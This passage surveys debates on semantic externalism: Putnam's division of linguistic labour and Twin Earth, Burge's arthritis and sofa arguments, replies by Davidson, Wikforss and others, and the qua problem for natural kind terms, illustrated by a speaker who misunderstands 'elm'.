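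Putnam concludes that the state of the whole community fixes the extension of such a word, and that nothing an average speaker acquires in learning the word does so. He thought that philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use, and not enough like steamships, which need a crew. Later philosophers extended the idea to other words, including words for social groups. *Linguistic labor and its division* (2019) argues that they often generalised too quickly from natural kinds and so misunderstood how other words get their extensions.

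### Words without experts

Putnam's conclusion about the community does not fit Oscar, because in 1750 there were no experts on water for him to rely on. Putnam mentions a possible division of labour across time, in which Oscar relies on chemists not yet born, but he does not develop the suggestion. Putnam instead appeals to the liquid around Oscar.

Putnam treats the ancient Greek word for gold in the same way. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold that Archimedes knew, but modern chemists could easily show it was something else. Putnam says the Greek word was never true of this metal, and that Archimedes would have been wrong to apply it. If Archimedes had watched the metal separate into two metals when melted, while his other samples did not, he would have had evidence that it was a different kind of thing. If someone had then told him about its structure, Putnam thinks he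 would have agreed that it was not gold. Ebbs (2020), in *Hilary Putnam's liberal naturalism about language use, reference, and truth*, credits Putnam with observing that scientists, too, may ask fruitful questions about a topic without having any beliefs that describe it accurately.

Samples do not always pick out a single kind. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which feel alike but have quite different compositions. Putnam says that if lakes on Earth had contained plenty of both H2O and XYZ, there would likewise have been two kinds of water. And if the samples had no underlying structure in common, their superficial features would determine what the word applied to. Experts also have interests other than structure. Rubies and sapphires are both aluminium oxide, but mineralogists still count them as distinct varieties.

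If the samples fix what a word is true of, the experts' contribution is unclear. Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, argues that Putnam uses "fix" in two senses. In one sense, a chemist fixes the extension of "gold" when she describes the metal's structure well enough for someone to sort real gold from imitations. In the other, the extension is already fixed if there is a fact about which things are gold, whether or not anyone can discover it. Briscoe thinks an ordinary speaker can fix the extension in this second sense by herself, simply by intending "gold" to apply to whatever has the same underlying structure as typical pieces of the metal. She may need an assayer to tell her whether a ring is gold, but not to give her word an extension. Briscoe concludes that people divide the labour of recognising things, and that this labour is not linguistic.

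The distinction is useful because *Linguistic labor and its division* describes linguistic labour as what "fixes or helps identify" a term's meaning and referent, and fixing is different from identifying. Putnam later wrote that expert knowledge does not explain why "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets. But Briscoe's account works better for gold than for elms. Someone who owns a gold ring can intend her word to apply to whatever is the same metal as the ring. Nora can't knowingly point to any elm. If she intends "elm" to apply to trees of the same kind as typical elms, someone else must have settled which trees those are. Briscoe replies that other people may causally enable a speaker to refer to something without making reference itself social. This may be only a disagreement about the word "social". Nora still needs other people to have attached the word to some trees,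 even if none of them has a botanist's expertise.

### A four-part account of meaning

Putnam still gave the speaker's mind a role in meaning. He proposed that a description of a word's meaning should have at least four parts, using "water" as his example. "Syntactic markers" give the word's grammatical category. "Semantic markers" give the very general category of thing the word stands for, such as an animal or a period of time. The "stereotype" is the set of conventional beliefs the community associates with the kind. The fourth part is the extension.

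| Part | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete | mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid | natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching |
| Extension | H2O, with or without impurities | XYZ, with or without impurities |

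The first three parts describe what a competent speaker has learned, but the extension does not, so Putnam can write "H2O" in the table without implying that Oscar had ever heard of hydrogen.

Putnam borrowed the idea of semantic markers, introduced by the philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, because some features are much harder to give up than others. We can easily imagine an albino tiger without stripes, but we need an elaborate story about robots to make sense of tigers that are not animals. Stripes therefore belong in the stereotype of a tiger, while "animal" is a marker.

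A stereotype need not be true. Putnam points out that in New England three hundred years ago, the stereotype of a witch included making pacts with Satan and causing sickness. His other example, that people think of gold as yellow although pure gold is nearly white, fails because pure gold is yellow. A feature belongs to the stereotype because speakers feel obliged to pass it on when they teach the word. To test this, Putnam imagines an adult with excellent English who has never learnt the word "tiger" and asks people what it means. If stripes belong to the stereotype, the people asked should typically mention them.

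On this account, Nora has the wrong stereotype of elms. She thinks of them as conifers, while most speakers think of them as deciduous trees. A teacher might doubt that she has properly acquired the word, but her mistake doesn't alter the entry for its extension. Putnam keeps the assumption that meaning determines extension by making the extension part of the meaning, but he gives up the assumption that a speaker's psychological state determines what she means.

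If a word's extension is part of its meaning, as Putnam holds, then "beech" and "Buche" are, oddly, exact synonyms even in the speech of someone who speaks English and German but doesn't know that they name the same tree. Leaving the extension out, as Putnam took David Lewis to propose, would also be odd, because "elm" and "beech" would then have the same meaning but different extensions. Platts, in *Kind Words and Understanding*, complains more generally that Putnam never properly says what a specification of meaning is for. The complaint has some force, because Putnam uses one description to record both which things "water" is true of and what a speaker understands, and these purposes may require different lists.

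### Speakers who have only heard of a kind

A speaker can have no false beliefs about a kind and still never have encountered it. Putnam was in roughly this position with molybdenum. He suggests that its stereotype might be only that it is a metal, but he could still wonder whether anyone could make pans out of it. The answer would depend on molybdenum, not on whatever metal he might have had in mind. If he learnt the word from people who were talking about molybdenum, he could ask about it without having seen any.

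A community may be able to name a kind that none of its members has encountered. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted gallium, scandium and germanium, and many of their properties, before anyone had found them. He could describe each element by its place in the periodic table, much as Le Verrier could describe Neptune by its effects. His readers could then have borrowed his names for the elements without a sample or his knowledge of chemistry. This seems to count against Putnam's view as David Wiggins summarises it in a passage Briscoe quotes, on which grasping what it takes for something to be a lemon or a tiger requires exposure to lemons or tigers.

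Burge makes a similar point about an imagined community that falsely believes that water exists. Burge thinks its members can still have the concept of water if they know enough about hydrogen and oxygen. Briscoe concludes that pointing to samples is not the only way to give a kind term its extension. People need contact either with the kind itself or with other kinds that let them form an adequate theory of it.

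Requiring contact with the kind would also lead to a puzzle about self-knowledge. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* sets out a typical version. Suppose I can know just by reflection that I have the concept of water, and also that nobody can have it without having interacted with water. Then I can know just by reflection that I have interacted with water. It seems absurd that I could know this without evidence about my surroundings. Mendeleev's elements give an independent reason to doubt that having the concept of a kind requires interacting with it.

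If Nora learned to recognise elms, she could find one in her garden, notice when a nursery had sold her the wrong tree, and teach other people which trees the word applies to. She could also check what she had told her visitor without asking a gardener. But learning to recognise elms would not change what it takes for her statement to be true. Merely having come across an elm, as she may have done as a child, adds even less, since it may have had no effect on how she now uses the word.

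### Does understanding require recognition?

Michael Dummett tied understanding more closely to recognition than Putnam did. Brzozowski (2013) explains in *How to Frege–Dummett a Putnam* that, for Dummett, part of the sense of a word such as "book" is a "criterion of application". Grasping this criterion means being able to judge whether simple statements like "That is a book" are true. Nora can't judge whether "That is an elm" is true of the tree in front of her, so by this standard she has an incomplete grasp of the word.

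Dummett also thought that Putnam's examples differ in an important way. A person can fully understand "gold" without being able to detect a good imitation. Elms and beeches, however, differ in ways visible to the naked eye, such as their leaves and bark, and Briscoe infers that someone who cannot tell them apart only partly understands the words, if at all. According to Briscoe, such a speaker can use "elm" correctly only to pass on what others have said, to ask questions such as "Is that an elm?", or to make the empty remark that "elm" refers to elms. But this list leaves out orders. If Nora ordered five elms from a nursery and it sent beeches, it would have got her order wrong.

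Putnam can reply that communities differ in how much recognition they demand. He imagines a tribe, the Cheroquoi, whose members say that a person doesn't know their word for elms unless she can recognise an elm. English speakers expect each other to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. But in Briscoe's account, Wiggins objects that if Putnam is missing nothing about the meaning of "elm", there must be a sharp line between knowing what a word means and knowing facts about the world. Putnam draws a line, but he bases it on what speakers feel obliged to teach, and he allows that what they teach may be false.

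Dummett and Putnam disagree less about reference than this dispute suggests. Dummett held that knowledge matters to a word's sense, but he denied that each speaker must have all of it herself. If she had to, she could not rely on the generally accepted way of applying the word, or on the division of labour. Dummett therefore gives no reason to think that Nora's word fails to refer to elms.

Gareth Evans made a stricter demand. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* (2020) traces his disagreement with Putnam to a "principle of discrimination", which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. Evans developed it from Bertrand Russell's idea that a person cannot think about something without knowing which thing it is. For Evans, knowing which thing it is means being able to distinguish it from everything else, for example by perceiving it, being able to recognise it, or knowing something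 true of it alone. Nora cannot do this for elms, unless thinking of them as the trees her aunt called "elms" is enough.

Defenders of Putnam can answer that the principle is about thinking, and that a word may refer to something even if the speaker's own thoughts do not single it out. A bolder answer is that the principle is too strict even for thought. In Putnam's story, Twin Earth is in our own galaxy, so XYZ is an actual liquid that Oscar could not tell from water. It would be strange if a lake of XYZ on a planet he had never heard of prevented him from thinking about water. Evans could say that a thinker only has to tell a kind apart from others in her own surroundings, but Nora fails even that test, since there may be beeches and elms in the same lane.

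Evans's other account of names relies less on recognition. Briscoe reports that, for Evans, a speaker generally intends a name to refer to whatever is the main source of the information she associates with it. If this account applies to kinds, it matters where Nora's belief about conifers came from. If she misread a book about elms, elms could still be the main source. If somebody had shown her a row of spruces and called them elms, most of her information might have come from spruces, and her word would be more likely to refer to them.

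Jessica Brown defends recognition differently, arguing that members of a community with no science could recognise gold itself, not just a golden appearance, even if other kinds look the same. A man can recognise his wife at the station even if she has an identical twin in Australia whom he would mistake for her. Similarly, Oscar might be able to recognise water even though he would mistake the lookalike liquid on Twin Earth for it.

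Putnam need not disagree, since he allows that people could recognise water before they knew its structure. Brown's account could help him explain how the first users of "gold" attached the word to a metal rather than a colour. But it explains reference only for speakers who can recognise the kind, and Nora cannot. She still has to borrow the word from someone who can, or from someone who borrowed it in turn.

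### Is a borrowed word incomplete?

One might conclude that Nora's own word "elm" has an incomplete meaning, because she would accept correction from a botanist. On this view, her word means something vague like "some large tree or other", and the botanist supplies the rest when she asks him, so Nora herself has no word that is true of exactly the elms, even though English does.

Putnam answers, "Cooperation isn't vagueness." If Nora's word "elm" were merely vague, it would apply to beeches, or beeches would at least be borderline cases, like a plant that is neither clearly a tree nor clearly a shrub. But she thinks that a beech either is an elm or is not, and that someone else could tell her which. When the botanist says that the tree is a beech, she takes him to have found out something about it, and he hasn't made a vague word more precise.

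John Searle suggested instead that a speaker like Nora has a complete concept of her own, roughly a tree of the species that the experts she relies on call "elm". Putnam objected that this cannot be what "elm" means in English, since the German word "Ulme" has the same meaning and has nothing to do with what English experts say. Briscoe points out that Searle was describing the speaker's own understanding, not the word's meaning in English, so the objection does not apply to his view.

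Even if Searle is right about Nora, her word is true only of elms, provided that the experts use theirs for elms. It is less clear that he is right about every speaker, since a four-year-old can repeat at nursery school that there is an elm in her garden before she knows that some people are experts on trees.

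## Does a misunderstood word still express the ordinary concept?

If Nora's word "elm" refers to elms, she told her visitor something about elms. But she may have been thinking of something else, perhaps a tall conifer that she believes English speakers call "elm". Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that people who misunderstand a word can still think with the concept it ordinarily expresses, and that how others use the word partly determines which concept they have. These claims belong to a wider view, anti-individualism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes as the thesis that the nature of most mental states that represent things depends on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics.

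### Arthritis in the thigh

The argument has three steps and begins with a patient, whom later writers call Alf. He is rational and generally competent in English, and he has many beliefs about arthritis. He believes correctly that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that there are various kinds. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Alf is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

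In the second step, Burge imagines that Alf's life was physically the same from birth until this conversation. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and utters the same sounds at the same times. He picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nothing he heard ever counted for or against applying it to a thigh. The only difference is that the doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen around him also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so Alf's use of the word is correct.

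In the third step, Burge interprets the imagined case. In that community "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and Alf has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Burge concludes that this Alf doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. His belief is about a wider class of ailments, which philosophers have nicknamed "tharthritis", and it is true, whereas the actual Alf's belief is about arthritis and is false. The difference cannot come from the doctor's correction, because Alf already had the belief when he arrived. Burge adds that Alf could have died right after voicing his fear, before the doctor corrected him.

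Segal calls the second man Twin Alf and contrasts reports about the two men. Burge would say that "Alf thinks that he has developed arthritis in his thigh" is true and that the same report about Twin Alf is false. He would say this even if the reports are meant to capture how each man thinks of his ailment, not just which ailment he is thinking about.

On Twin Earth, the two communities have different liquids in their lakes, whereas Alf and Twin Alf have the same diseases around them and only the convention for using "arthritis" differs. A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a sample can settle what "water" applies to, but nobody could define "n-water", meaning water found in North America, by pointing to a glass of it, because the word would then apply to the whole natural kind, including water elsewhere. According to the review, "arthritis"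 doesn't name a natural kind either. It covers diseases that have only symptoms in common and that a definition groups together. The community's definition therefore has to determine what the word applies to, as the liquid did in Putnam's story, and the argument extends to many words that have nothing to do with natural kinds.

Alf's ignorance also differs from that of Putnam's laymen, who rely on experts to test metals. Alf could have learned from any dictionary that arthritis affects only the joints. The argument requires that he can think with a concept he incompletely understands. Burge says that an ordinary factual mistake, such as taking a sprained ankle for an arthritic one, would not be enough. Wikforss explains why in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*. If the claim that arthritis affects only the joints is just empirical, a community that denies it may have a different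 theory of the same disease, and Alf and Twin Alf may have the same concept.

### What the doctor corrects

Alf's response to the doctor is an example of deference, a speaker's readiness to let other people's usage or knowledge correct her own use of a word. He accepts that he was wrong about his thigh and doesn't protest that what he said was true in his own sense of "arthritis". If he had been thinking about tharthritis, the doctor's remark would have given him a reason to change his vocabulary but no reason to give up his belief about his leg. Burge therefore takes the doctor to have corrected a belief about arthritis. He explains our reports of such beliefs partly by the fact that people hold themselves to their community's standards when they may have misused a word.

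Alf also learns something about the word. Burge can accept this because, like the philosopher W. V. Quine, he doubts that mistakes about concepts can be separated cleanly from mistakes about the world. According to Wikforss, Burge counts Alf's error as linguistic in the sense that people would check it in a dictionary or against their intuitions as native speakers, without needing to examine patients. Looking up "arthritis" corrects both Alf's use of the word and his belief about the disease.

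Some corrections concern only the word. Suppose a man thinks a dozen is ten and orders a dozen eggs for ten guests. When twelve eggs arrive, he will correctly say that he wanted ten. He already had the concept of ten and another word for it. Alf has no such alternative. If the doctor asked him what he had meant, he could only say something like "the thing I've got in my ankles", and that is arthritis. Nora would probably answer that she meant whatever tree her aunt was writing about.

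### A concept of his own

On the rival reading, Alf had the concept of tharthritis, not arthritis. He truly believed that he had tharthritis in his thigh, and falsely believed that "arthritis" was the English word for tharthritis. He and Twin Alf therefore had the same belief about their thighs, but only Alf was wrong about the word.

Tim Crane defended a version of this in *All the Difference in the World* (1991). Since the two men have the same dispositions and a mistaken belief about a word would explain the case, he saw no need to give them different concepts. Kent Bach, in *Thought and Reference* (1987), objected to drawing conclusions about thoughts from the way people report them. People may naturally use "arthritis" to report Alf's belief even if the word doesn't capture exactly what he has in mind.

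In *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, Sawyer (2003) notes that Burge objects to the rival reading because it requires widespread reinterpretation of what people say. Burge does not claim that this reading is inconsistent, and Sawyer points out that he never offered his thought experiments as deductive proofs. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* also defends Burge against the suggestion that Alf has an alternative concept that matches his incorrect understanding.

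Brian Loar was more willing to accept the ordinary reports. In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988) he describes Paul, an English boy whose French nanny always calls the cats around them "chats". Paul comes to believe what he would express as "All chats have tails". Later he hears other people talk about "cats", without realising that these are the same animals, and comes to believe that all cats have tails. "Paul believes that all cats have tails" correctly reports either belief, but the two beliefs play different parts in his reasoning. Loar concludes that such reports give a belief's "social content", which is distinct from its "psychological content". On this view, Alf and Twin Alf could have beliefs with the same psychological content but different social content.

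Philosophers usually call the shared part "narrow content", and they disagree about whether anyone can say what it is. David Chalmers thinks that the narrow content of Alf's thought includes pains in the thigh, because Alf cannot rule out by reflection alone that arthritis occurs there. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge replies that the descriptive notions used to specify narrow content themselves depend on relations to a wider environment. Wikforss regards narrow content as a partial defeat for individualists, since it concedes Burge's view of reference and truth. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks that both sides have conceded too much, and that the argument falls far short of showing what they think it shows. But if Loar is right, Alf still has a false belief about arthritis, whatever he shares with Twin Alf.

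Donald Davidson rejected this conclusion in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, using a mistake of his own. He had believed that arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and did not know that gout counted as arthritis. When a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. Davidson then imagines that he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both say that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they express the same belief. But a distant doctor trying to diagnose Carl might be misled by a report of Davidson's belief unless also told that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that he and Arthur had different thoughts.

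Davidson anticipates the answer that the original report was true but misleading, and replies that what one belief is about depends on the speaker's other beliefs. The "true but misleading" answer seems better than he allows. In the addition, the caller attributes a belief about arthritis to Davidson, so if Davidson lacked the ordinary concept, the addition would be inaccurate in the same way as the report it was meant to correct.

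Davidson also explains deference differently. On his account, it is often reasonable to hold people responsible for knowing what their words mean, and using words as others do can help people understand one another. He thinks neither fact settles what a speaker believed before anyone corrected him. Deference alone is therefore not conclusive evidence for Burge. Still, on Davidson's general approach to meaning, an interpreter looks for what would make best sense of a speaker's behaviour, and Alf's behaviour includes consulting the doctor and accepting the correction. Jackman argues in *Individualism and Interpretation* that this approach allows social usage to help determine what a speaker means.

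Davidson's main worry is about self-knowledge. People usually know what they believe without gathering evidence, but if Alf only partly understands "arthritis", he may only partly understand his own belief. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* replies that the problem of telling one's thoughts apart from similar ones is at least as serious for individualists. Davidson's own treatment of Twin Earth suggests a further reply. He says that people on both planets answer correctly when asked what they believe, because they answer in their own words. Likewise, if asked, Alf will say that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and on Burge's view that is what he believes.

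Giving mistaken speakers their own concepts also makes disagreement hard to explain. Wikforss points out that if Davidson and Arthur have different concepts because they disagree about the causes of arthritis, two people who disagree about the leaves of elms will be talking about different trees. Some philosophers of science once accepted a similar result for physics, concluding that relativity and classical mechanics do not formally contradict each other because they define mass differently. It seems more sensible to say that the theories make conflicting claims about mass, and that Nora and a botanist disagree about elms.

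### Is the mistake about the concept at all?

Wikforss wants to avoid both narrow content and private concepts. She accepts that Alf has the ordinary concept and a false belief about arthritis, but denies that his mistake is conceptual. In her view, he has the concept because he uses "arthritis" correctly most of the time, not because he relies on experts. Twin Alf could then have the same concept, even though his community has a different theory of arthritis. In a later version of the argument, which Sawyer quotes, Wikforss suggests that the imagined community could be our own in the future, after doctors discover that arthritis can affect the ligaments.

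Burge can point to the dictionary, but Wikforss replies that dictionaries change when theories change. To show that the imagined community's word has a different meaning, Burge would need a strong distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which his sympathy with Quine seems to rule out. Wikforss does reinterpret speakers whose usage is wildly different from everyone else's. Burge himself mentions someone who thinks "orangutan" is a word for a fruit drink. When this person asks for more orangutan at breakfast, we should not conclude that he believes he has been drinking apes.

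Sawyer answers that Wikforss confuses what Alf's community can find out with what is true in the story. For all Alf's neighbours know, their doctors may be wrong about arthritis, but Burge has stipulated that "arthritis" applies only to ailments of the joints in one community and more widely in the other. Wikforss had objected to stipulating that a statement is a conceptual truth, since Burge also appeals to intuitions about actual English. This stipulation is more modest because it concerns only which ailments each word is true of. If those ailments differ, the words express different concepts, whether or not the dictionary definition is a truth of meaning.

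Wikforss could still deny that the two words must be true of different ailments. She imagines a virus that causes the inflammation in the joints and turns out to inflame the ligaments too. Then the first community might well have been wrong about where arthritis occurs. But if the diseases have only their symptoms and a definition in common, it is hard to see what would make either community wrong about which ailments its word applies to. Wikforss describes a possible case, but not the one Burge had in mind. In both cases, the actual Alf has the ordinary concept of arthritis and a false belief about it.

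### Doubts about sofas

Burge also has an argument in which the speaker need not misunderstand anything, which Sawyer discusses at length, drawing on Burge's *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986). A man can reliably pick out sofas and knows what everyone says about them, but he begins to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He proposes reasonable tests of this theory. In an imagined community, a physically identical man has the same suspicion and is right, because the objects there that look like sofas are works of art or religious objects. Most of these objects, which Sawyer calls "safos", would collapse under a person's weight.

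The first man has false beliefs about sofas but is right about what people around him think. The second has true beliefs about safos but wrongly supposes that most people take them for furniture. Burge concludes that the two men have different thoughts. He describes the first man's problem as "nonstandard theory". This man may understand the word perfectly well and doubt what everybody else says about the things it applies to.

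Everyone except the sofa sceptic would say that sofas are upholstered seats for two or more people. Burge calls such a statement a "meaning-giving normative characterisation". The most competent speakers arrive at it by reflecting on typical examples, and their agreement settles what the word means in the language. But they could have misdescribed the examples, so a competent speaker can coherently doubt the statement. Burge therefore holds that social practice is often not the final authority on what people think. This goes beyond the case of Alf, who accepted the doctor's correction immediately, because the sofa sceptic would give up his view only if the tests went against him.

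Sawyer holds that both arguments rest on the principle that what a concept refers to helps determine which concept it is. The two communities have different objects in their living rooms, so Wikforss cannot say they have different theories of the same thing. A critic might still say that a man with such a strange theory of sofas doesn't fully understand what a sofa is. Sawyer replies that grasping a concept is different from being able to explain it. Someone who also calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has an incomplete grasp, whereas the sceptic sorts sofas correctly and only describes them badly. Nora's grasp of "elm" is weak by this test, since she cannot sort the trees either, but Burge's original argument allows her to think about elms with an incomplete grasp.

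### Rejecting "Every vixen is a vixen"

Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that a speaker can understand a sentence without accepting it, even one as basic as "Every vixen is a vixen" (a vixen is a female fox). He describes two native speakers of English who reject that sentence. A sofa sceptic, by contrast, would presumably accept that every sofa is a sofa.

Peter believes that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. He has also read a conspiracy theory and now believes that foxes have never existed. Since he thinks there are no vixens, he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false. Stephen believes in foxes, but he thinks that some of their evolutionary ancestors are borderline cases of "vixen". On his theory of vagueness, calling a borderline case a vixen is neither true nor false. On the logic he accepts, "If this is a vixen,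 then it is a vixen" also lacks a truth value when "this" refers to a borderline case. He therefore thinks that "Every vixen is a vixen" is not true either, and does not assent to it.

Peter and Stephen learned "every" and "vixen" in the usual way, and in most conversations nobody would notice anything odd about how they use the words. Friends may think their theories are silly, but they argue with the two men rather than correct their English. Williamson concludes that both men understand "Every vixen is a vixen" and have unorthodox beliefs about it. If speakers can understand that sentence without accepting it, there is little hope of finding another that everyone who understands it must accept. Deference plays no part in these cases, since both men know that most people disagree with them and think the majority is wrong.

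Inferentialists hold that a word's meaning depends on the inferences that speakers are ready to make with it. Paul Boghossian, for example, has argued that to mean *if* by a word, a speaker must be disposed to reason with it in certain basic ways. An inferentialist can say that Peter and Stephen still have the usual disposition to accept the sentence but that their theories override it, much as someone may know that two lines are equal and still see one as longer. Williamson answers that they could lose this disposition after years of following their theories and still talk to other people without difficulty.

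An inferentialist may then say that Peter has changed the meaning of "every". But then it is hard to explain why he seems to be contradicting his friends, and why he could come to agree with them without learning a new word. Boghossian's side does better to ask what gives a logical word its meaning if no particular inference is essential to it. Williamson answers that a speaker's overall use of a word matters, and that competence in other respects can make up for a lapse in one. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the usual use a speaker needs to keep.

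Robert Brandom, another inferentialist, offers a theory of belief reports that could help with Burge's original case. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, argues that the theory yields a new reply to Burge, but that Brandom cannot use it together with the rest of his inferentialism.

The inferentialist's question about logical words is less pressing for "elm". People have attached "elm" to actual trees, and Nora got the word from them, whereas there is no sample of *every* to point to. It is also hard to say which inference about elms she had to accept. Many people wrongly think that bananas grow on trees (the banana plant is a giant herb), but they are still thinking about bananas. Nora may likewise reject "If it's an elm, it isn't a conifer" and still be thinking about elms.

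## How much ignorance or error would break the link?

If Nora can be wrong about any one fact about elms and still be thinking about elms, perhaps she could be wrong about nearly all of those facts. Putnam thought a speaker had to know some minimum about a kind, but mainly in order to understand its term. He imagines a man with otherwise normal English who knows only that "tiger" is true of some physical objects. The man can say that tigers take up space, ask for a tiger, or ask whether something is a tiger. Putnam holds that the man's word is true of exactly the same animals as everyone else's, but nobody would say he knows what "tiger" means.

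### What a speaker has to know

Putnam prefers to ask whether someone has "acquired" a word, because "knowing its meaning" suggests that a learner comes to possess a thing called the meaning. To have acquired "tiger", a speaker must use it well enough that people don't say she has no idea what a tiger is. The word as she uses it must also apply to tigers, which depends on her place in the world and in her linguistic community. Someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects fails the first condition. A speaker on Twin Earth could meet it and still not have acquired our word, if the striped animals there had a silicon-based chemistry.

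The test of use is stricter for some words than for others. English speakers have to know that tigers have stripes, which are part of the stereotype, but they don't have to know the shape of an elm leaf. Someone who knows only that tigers are large cats has partly acquired the word. Putnam compares these standards to a driving test and to the expectation that dinner guests can use a knife and fork.

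Putnam also mentions a weaker requirement on reference. People treat a speaker's word as having its standard extension only if the speaker has some ideas and skills connected with it. Putnam doesn't say how much is needed, but he seems to require very little. In one of his examples, a man points at a snowball and asks, "Is that a tiger?" There is little point in discussing tigers with him, but the answer to his question is no, and it would be hard to explain why it is no if his word were not true of tigers.

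Burge's speaker who asks for more "orangutan" at breakfast differs from the man with the snowball because he regularly uses the word for fruit juice. The man with the snowball has no use of his own that competes with the one he borrowed from other speakers. So a speaker's ignorance, however deep, seems less of a threat to reference than a regular practice of applying the word to something else.

Platts thinks that Putnam misdescribes ordinary understanding. Even if everyone who understands "tiger" must believe something about tigers, they need not all believe the same thing. A learner with eccentric interests might notice how tigers walk but ignore their stripes. The beliefs also need not be true or concern typical tigers. Platts imagines people who have reason to think that local conditions produce abnormal animals but cannot work out what a normal tiger is like. They could still use the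 word intelligibly and teach it to their children. On his view, an interpreter only has to be able to credit the speaker with some beliefs about tigers and make sense of why the speaker has them.

Platts adds that fluent speakers rely less on the stereotype than learners do. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that understanding a language, like understanding cricket, is largely a matter of habit. He also uses the snowball example against Putnam's claim that a person can use the name "Sanders" correctly while knowing nothing about Sanders except that people call him that. Platts objects that there would be just as little point in discussing Sanders with someone who pointed at a snowball and asked whether it was Sanders.

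Putnam could reply that he is describing a convention, and that English speakers do say that someone who has never heard of the stripes doesn't know what a tiger is. But then his minimum might reflect what people expect of one another more than what understanding consists in. Nora probably understands "elm" by Platts's standard, since it is easy to see how someone could come to think that elms are conifers, but she may not understand it by Putnam's. Either way, it doesn't follow that her word is true of anything but elms.

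### Which kind did the first speakers name?

Nora can refer to elms despite her ignorance because other people attached the word to them. Those people had nobody to borrow the reference from, so their beliefs may have mattered more. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny raise the difficulty in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987). Someone who points at an echidna and names its kind is also pointing at a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. The animal and the gesture are the same whichever kind she names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether she named the animal as an echidna or as a mammal.

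Devitt and Sterelny answer with a hybrid of the causal-historical theory and the description theory. The person who introduces the word must be in contact with a sample and think of it under some general category, such as "animal". This rules out, for example, that the word names the colour of the sample's spines. In *Natural kind terms again*, Raatikainen (2021) stresses that this is a small concession to the description theory, because a general category is far too little to identify the kind and the requirement applies only to the people who introduce the word. Devitt and Sterelny say that people who borrow the word need not have the right category in mind, so a child who picked up "elm" from conversation and took elms for a kind of bird could still refer to elms.

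"Animal" does not settle whether the word stands for echidnas or for all mammals, however. Raatikainen thinks Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) improved on earlier accounts by bringing in a range of samples, a range of "foils" (things the word should exclude), and some properties that regularly occur together. Speakers guess that a single underlying property helps to cause all of these properties, and the word then applies to whatever has that underlying property. If there is no such property, the word may fail to refer. Suppose the first users of "elm" had several sorts of elm as samples and beeches and oaks as foils. The foils keep the word from applying to all trees, and the variety of samples keeps it from applying only to the wych elm.

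A hybrid theory lets more errors defeat reference than Kripke and Putnam wanted. If the first people to use "cat" had to think of cats as animals, and cats were really robots, the word would have referred to nothing. The theory also risks a regress, since "animal" must have got its reference somehow, and children generally learn "dog" before "animal". Medieval writers were badly wrong about the nature of magnets, but their word for magnets presumably still referred to them.

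Some philosophers therefore look for a purely causal answer. Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a property "super-explanatory" if it explains why a kind's many other features occur together. Someone who names a cat has noticed features such as its whiskers and its way of hunting. Being a cat explains nearly all of these, whereas being a mammal explains only some, and having whiskers does not explain the rest. Perhaps that is why "cat" stands for cats, whatever the speaker believes. But if the first sample of an elm was a wych elm, being a wych elm would explain more of its features than being an elm does, so "elm" should exclude other elm species. To avoid this result, a defender of the causal answer has to appeal to a variety of samples, as Stanford and Kitcher do.

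It would also help if every individual belonged to a single hierarchy of kinds, with one essence at each level. Judith Crane notes that philosophers of language tend to ask what kinds must be like for words to refer to them directly, while philosophers of science ask what kinds do in scientific work. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki draw on her work to argue that scientists' kinds don't fit one hierarchy. A Newtonian fluid, for instance, belongs to one classification in physics and another in chemistry.

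Another option is to accept that early speakers did not completely settle what their terms referred to. Hartry Field (1973) argued that Newton's "mass" partially referred to two quantities that later physicists distinguished, relativistic mass and proper mass. Raatikainen thinks kind terms can also start out somewhat indeterminate and become more precise. Iikawa and Sasaki object that people in the sixteenth century could not tell water from XYZ, so on this view their word would have partially referred to both. Calling a glass of XYZ "water" would then not have been clearly false.

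The objection works only if being unable to tell two things apart is enough for partial reference. A causal theorist can reply that the term must have some connection with both things. Newton's "mass" had such a connection, through a role in physics that neither later quantity fills perfectly. But nobody on Earth had ever applied "water" to XYZ, so on this view the sixteenth-century word still refers to water.

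### When a mistake changes the reference

Even a successful naming may not fix a word's reference permanently. Gareth Evans made this point in 1973 with the name "Madagascar". He quoted Isaac Taylor's *Names and Their History* (1898), according to which Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and so gave the island a corrupt form of the name of part of the African mainland. According to University of Washington lecture notes on Evans, he agreed with Kripke that naming has a causal component but thought the causal theory needed amendment.

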